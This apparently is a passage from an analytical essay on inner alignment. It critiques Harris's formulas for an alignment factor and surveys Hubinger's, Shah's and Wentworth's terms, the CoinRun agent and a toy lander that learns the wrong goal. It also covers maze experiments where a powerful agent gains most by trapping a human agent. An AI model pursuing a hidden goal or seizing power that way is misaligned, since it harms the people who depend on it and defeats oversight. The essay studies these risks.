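The run that alternates between 1.70 and 2.20 shows where the push comes from. Its average position is 1.95, slightly to the left of the minimum at 2. The slope there is −3.5, which by itself would move the parameter right. But the valley is steeper on its right side than on its left, so the swings add an average of 3.5 in the other direction, which cancels the slope at 1.95. The curvature at that point is about 66, just below the stability threshold, 2/ε, of 66.7. The oscillation has therefore moved the average from the bottom of the valley to a point where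 the curvature is close to the limit for this learning rate. G has no such role here, since it stays at about 16 for as long as the run continues.

So L, with corrections that depend on the learning rate, describes gradient descent much better than G does, which also changes the answer to Steiner's question about annealing. Harris had replied that random jumps would give the optimizer a new mesa-objective, made up of the gradients and an annealing term. In standard annealing, the computer proposes a random move and always accepts it if the loss falls. If the loss would rise by Δ, it accepts the move with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that it gradually lowers. In the example, a jump to the hilltop raises the loss by 5 from the shallow valley and by 32 from the deep one. At a temperature of 5, the computer accepts the first jump 37% of the time and the second less than 0.2%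 of the time. The jumps in Steiner's version also depend on the height of the loss. Neither version uses the size of the gradients, so annealing adds a wider search for a low L.

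## Do the definitions capture inner alignment?

Replacing G with L would correct the error about what gradient descent optimizes, but the definitions would still treat the human designer as the base optimizer and gradient descent as the mesa-optimizer, which is also disputed. Hubinger explained on AXRP that someone who builds another optimizer above gradient descent to improve it is doing meta-optimization, and Harris's designer is in roughly that position.

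Adam Shimi called this a brilliant idea. On the usual account, one has to explain whether and why gradient descent would produce an optimizer and delegate work to it. A person who starts a training run has obviously delegated work, so no such explanation is needed.

Rohin Shah's draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter also adopted the scheme. Shah explained that the alignment factor is a ratio measuring how much the mesa-optimizer's progress also brings progress on the base objective, since the mesa-optimizer is the one that acts. The draft also repeated the claim about G that Harris withdrew in his reply.

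### The exchange with Hubinger

Hubinger's terminology post of 9 November 2020 gave the two meanings of inner alignment different names. A system's behavioral objective is the goal it appears to pursue. Formally, it is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, would recover. A system has "objective robustness", the broader meaning, if pursuing its behavioral objective perfectly would also serve the base objective. Hubinger reserves "inner alignment" for the narrower meaning, which is one way to get objective robustness. In these terms, Barnett's moon lander lacks objective robustness.

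Hubinger treats capability separately. A system has "capability robustness" if it still performs well on its behavioral objective in new situations. It needs both this robustness and a good objective to avoid actions that people would judge harmful.

Harris commented that he did not see objective robustness as a separate concept from inner alignment. He counted three levels of optimizers: the researcher, the agent, and any mesa-optimizer the agent produces. Inner alignment could then describe the relation between each level and the next. Hubinger's "intent alignment", which concerns whether the agent's apparent goal is good for people, would become inner alignment between the researcher and the agent. Harris found it promising that a concept developed to describe the internals of machines also applied to the people who build them.

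Hubinger accepted this as a valid way of looking at the situation but did not find it helpful. He replied that gradient descent isn't an agent in any meaningful sense, and he doubted that one can understand it as "trying" to do anything. Harris answered that his scheme should also cover other optimizers, including those people might think of as reward-maximizing agents.

That answer works better for the comment than for the original post. In the comment, the researcher delegates to the agent, which may well have a different goal. In the post, the designer delegates to gradient descent, which follows the slope of whatever loss the designer supplies, and the network is only what gradient descent produces. Once L replaces G, gradient descent has no separate goal that could conflict with the designer's.

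In a draft opinion on Hubinger's post, Shah raised a doubt that affects both schemes. He expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives, so he preferred not to separate the two as much. If he is right, a formula that splits a result into capability and alignment may impose a division that doesn't naturally exist.

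A later reviewer of Hubinger's post found its definitions confusing and asked for mathematical notation and a precise treatment in at least one very simple model. The reviewer imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous system, and could not tell in what sense this person lacked capability robustness. Harris's post has notation and a simple model, but its formulas describe the training process, while Hubinger's terms describe the trained system.

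### A network with the wrong goal

Most writers on inner alignment worry about a network that scores well in training while pursuing something else. A version of Barnett's lander with two weights is enough to test Harris's formulas on this case.

Suppose the network scores each patch of ground by adding w₁ if the patch has flags and w₂ if it is red. The lander then heads for the patch with the highest score. In training, every landing pad has flags and is red, and all other ground has neither. The right score is 1 for a pad and 0 for anything else. Ground with neither feature always scores 0, so only the pads matter to the loss:

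L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

The two slopes are equal, so both weights move by the same amount at every step. With a small enough learning rate, they stop when they add up to 1. How much each weight contributes to that sum depends on the starting weights.

| | Flag follower | Color follower |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | ½, −½ | −½, ½ |
| Final weights | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Loss in training | ½ → 0 | ½ → 0 |
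| Gradient size G | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| α in training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Final loss on a blue pad | 0 | ½ |

Given a blue pad and a red crater, the first lander goes to the pad and the second goes into the crater. Yet L and G have the same values in both runs at every step, so no formula that uses only L and G can distinguish the runs. Either both runs reach a given threshold for high α or neither does. Using L as the mesa-objective doesn't help, because α is then 1 for both.

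Harris required α to stay high when the data change, so he did not rely on a single value. His definition of generalization gives one way to apply this requirement, by keeping the run and changing only the designer's objective. For a designer who cares about blue pads, the loss is ½(w₁ − 1)². It falls from 0.125 to 0 in the first run and from 1.125 to 0.5 in the second. Dividing each drop by the change in G gives an α of 0.06 for the flag follower and 0.31 for the color follower. The color follower lands worse but scores higher because it started further from the right answer and had more room to improve.

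The other way is to change the dataset and train again, as in Harris's definition of robustness. If half the pads in the new dataset are blue, both runs end with weights of 1 and 0, which are the flag follower's weights. Their alignment factors are 0.25 and 0.46. Retraining has repaired the second network, so its new α does not measure the alignment of the lander that would have gone into the crater.

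In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah described concerns about inner alignment as primarily worries about underspecification. For any training set, many different models reach a low loss, and which one training produces is more or less arbitrary. He was commenting on a paper by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and others, who trained image classifiers that differed only in details such as the random seed. The standard deviation of the classifiers' performance was 0.001 on ordinary test images and between 0.002 and 0.024 on various kinds of corrupted images. Shah said that even 0.024, an outlier, is not huge, so these experiments show that the effect exists but not that it is severe.

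### Is the missing information part of the objective?

One can also deny that the color follower is an inner alignment failure. In a discussion of Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), John Wentworth argued that an objective has no definite meaning apart from its data. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in a dataset has the same effect as swapping them in the loss function, so bad training data are as much a fault in the objective as a bad formula is. If outer alignment also covers the data, solving it means ensuring that any optimal solution to the training problem is a good one. The lander's designer has not done this, because every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is a global minimum, including the pair that leads into the crater.

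Wentworth would reserve the term "inner alignment" for cases where the search for a solution is imperfect and something inside the system exploits the imperfection. On this view, Harris's Optimizer B isn't an inner alignment failure either, because nothing manipulated it into missing the global minimum.

Demski was not persuaded that problems should be divided this way. He thought that training often has to proceed without enough information to score every candidate, and that inner alignment problems arise from how the algorithm fills the gap. In the lander example, the starting weights fill it. He also saw no reason a problem couldn't be both an outer and an inner alignment problem.

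Wentworth's argument is a problem for Harris's definitions regardless of who is right about the terms. Harris treats a change of dataset as one kind of perturbation and a change of objective, which he calls generalization, as another. But his loss is an average over the training examples, so changing the examples changes the objective. The two definitions for capability then describe the same property.

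### Putting the network in the mesa-optimizer's place

Definition 2 can also take the trained network as the mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues did in 2019. It then needs a formula for the network's own goal. Take the CoinRun agent, which earns 10 points per coin and learned to run to the end of the level. Suppose that training raises the share of levels it finishes from 0 to 90%. The share of coins it collects also rises from 0 to 90% when the coins lie at the end, but only to 30% when they lie elsewhere. (These percentages are invented for the example.)

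If the agent's goal is to reach the end, its progress on that goal is 0.9 in both settings. The average reward rises by 9 points with the coins at the end and by 3 with the coins elsewhere, so α drops from 10 to 3.3. This is the result one would want, because the agent is as capable as before but pursuing its goal benefits the designer less.

If an observer instead assumes that the agent's goal is to get the coin, the agent's progress is 0.9 in the first setting and 0.3 in the second, and α is 10 in both. The same behavior now looks like a loss of capability with perfect alignment. Harris's equation C(base) = α × C(mesa) holds either way, since 3.3 × 0.9 and 10 × 0.3 both come to about 3. But it separates capability from alignment correctly only if someone already knows the goal, and Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to get evidence about it.

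### Harris's later definitions

By 2022, Harris distinguished capability from alignment differently. In a discussion about steering companies, he suggested as a rule of thumb that a capability makes goals easier for a system to achieve, averaged over the goals it might have, while alignment makes the kinds of goals the operator doesn't want relatively harder to achieve. He counted iterating quickly as closer to a capability, because it helps a company with almost any goal, and a specific mission statement as closer to alignment.

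Suppose that a wanted goal and an unwanted one each take a company 10 units of effort. Quick iteration might reduce both to 5, which halves the average and leaves the ratio between them at 1. A mission statement might change the effort to 8 for the wanted goal and 12 for the unwanted one. The average is still 10, but the unwanted goal now takes one and a half times as much effort as the wanted one. If the statement instead reduces the wanted goal to 5 and leaves the unwanted one at 10, it improves both capability and alignment. Harris accepted such overlaps and called the distinction a spectrum. He noted that most mission statements have several plausible interpretations and make a company better at pursuing all of them.

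This rule requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, whereas the 2020 formulas require knowing which goal the system has. Harris pointed out that the list may change, because a system that improves its own perception can tell more outcomes apart and so can have more finely specified goals.

The rule also seems to reverse his earlier conclusion that extra neurons improve alignment. A larger network can usually fit a wide range of datasets more easily than a smaller one, whatever the designer wants from it, so under the rule extra neurons would mainly improve capability.

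### Alignment as a correlation

Harris also measured alignment between two agents in experiments at Gladstone AI. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Simon Suo (2022) placed the agents in a small maze, with Agent H representing a human and Agent A a powerful AI. Harris and Suo drew many pairs of random reward functions. For each pair, they first let H learn the best way to act as if A did not yet exist, then froze H's behavior and let A learn the best response to it. This gives A a large advantage, reflecting the assumption that a powerful AI learns much faster than people do.

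They then calculated how valuable each position is to each agent, whatever its goal happens to be. They call this quantity POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s specifies where both agents are, R(s) is the agent's immediate reward there, and V(s) is the total reward it can expect from that point on. The average is over all the reward functions. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agents look, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ.

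This gives two measures of alignment. The correlation between the agents' rewards measures how similar their goals are. The correlation between their POWERs across all positions measures whether the same positions are useful to both. On a three-by-three grid, identical rewards gave a POWER correlation of 1, which follows mathematically from the setup. Unrelated rewards gave about −0.5, so positions that were useful to one agent tended to be bad for the other. When the researchers mixed the two cases, the POWER correlation stayed negative until the reward correlation reached about 0.2.

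The maze had 31 cells, and the agents' rewards were unrelated throughout. Harris and Suo compared agents with short and long planning horizons, with and without a rule against occupying the same cell. The POWER correlations were:

| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long horizon (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule against sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost options when they were adjacent and so both did better apart. It made far-sighted agents more opposed. A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in the maze's dead-end corridor. Evidence of this option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

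The setup partly explains why agents with unrelated goals end up in conflict even when they can't block each other. The reward functions assign a separate random value to every combination of the two agents' positions, so every move A makes to increase its own reward also changes H's. Real agents with unrelated goals, by contrast, may often be able to ignore each other.

Harris and Suo warned that two agents' rewards can be strongly correlated and still conflict at the outcome that matters most. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, which A values at 1 to 100. H agrees with A on all of them except A's favorite, which is worth 0 to H. The correlation is 0.94, yet a capable A will pursue the outcome that H likes least. Harris and Suo concluded that a correlation coefficient is not a useful alignment metric for any real-world application.

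A commenter raised a different problem, which is that two agents might want exactly the same house but know little about each other. Each might protect itself and gather resources to make sure the house gets built, and they could end up fighting. Harris agreed that the model is of little help with such cases, since it assumes that A knows H's behavior perfectly and that H never considers that A exists.

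In these experiments the researchers chose the rewards themselves, so they never had to find out what either agent wanted.

### Measuring a goal that nobody wrote down

Other researchers have worked on that step. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning to define a score for how strongly a system's behavior is directed at a goal, and gives algorithms for computing it. The score can refer to one known goal, a set of candidate goals, or just a set of variables that the goal might involve. The last two options are relevant to a hidden goal because they don't require the investigator to know it in advance.

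For the CoinRun agent, the candidate goals might be reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. If every coin is at the end, both goals lead to the same moves, and no score based on behavior in those levels can distinguish them. Levels with the coin elsewhere can reveal the difference, so a measure of this kind still depends on someone finding situations where the candidate goals lead to different moves.

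*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. Behavioral tests depend on how that model defines goals and agents, and tests of a network's internal states depend on what those states mean. Both kinds of test also assume that investigators can list the possible goals and specify them precisely. In the lander example, an investigator whose list includes color can discover why the lander flew into the crater, but one whose list contains only flags would conclude that it is bad at finding flags and record a failure of capability.
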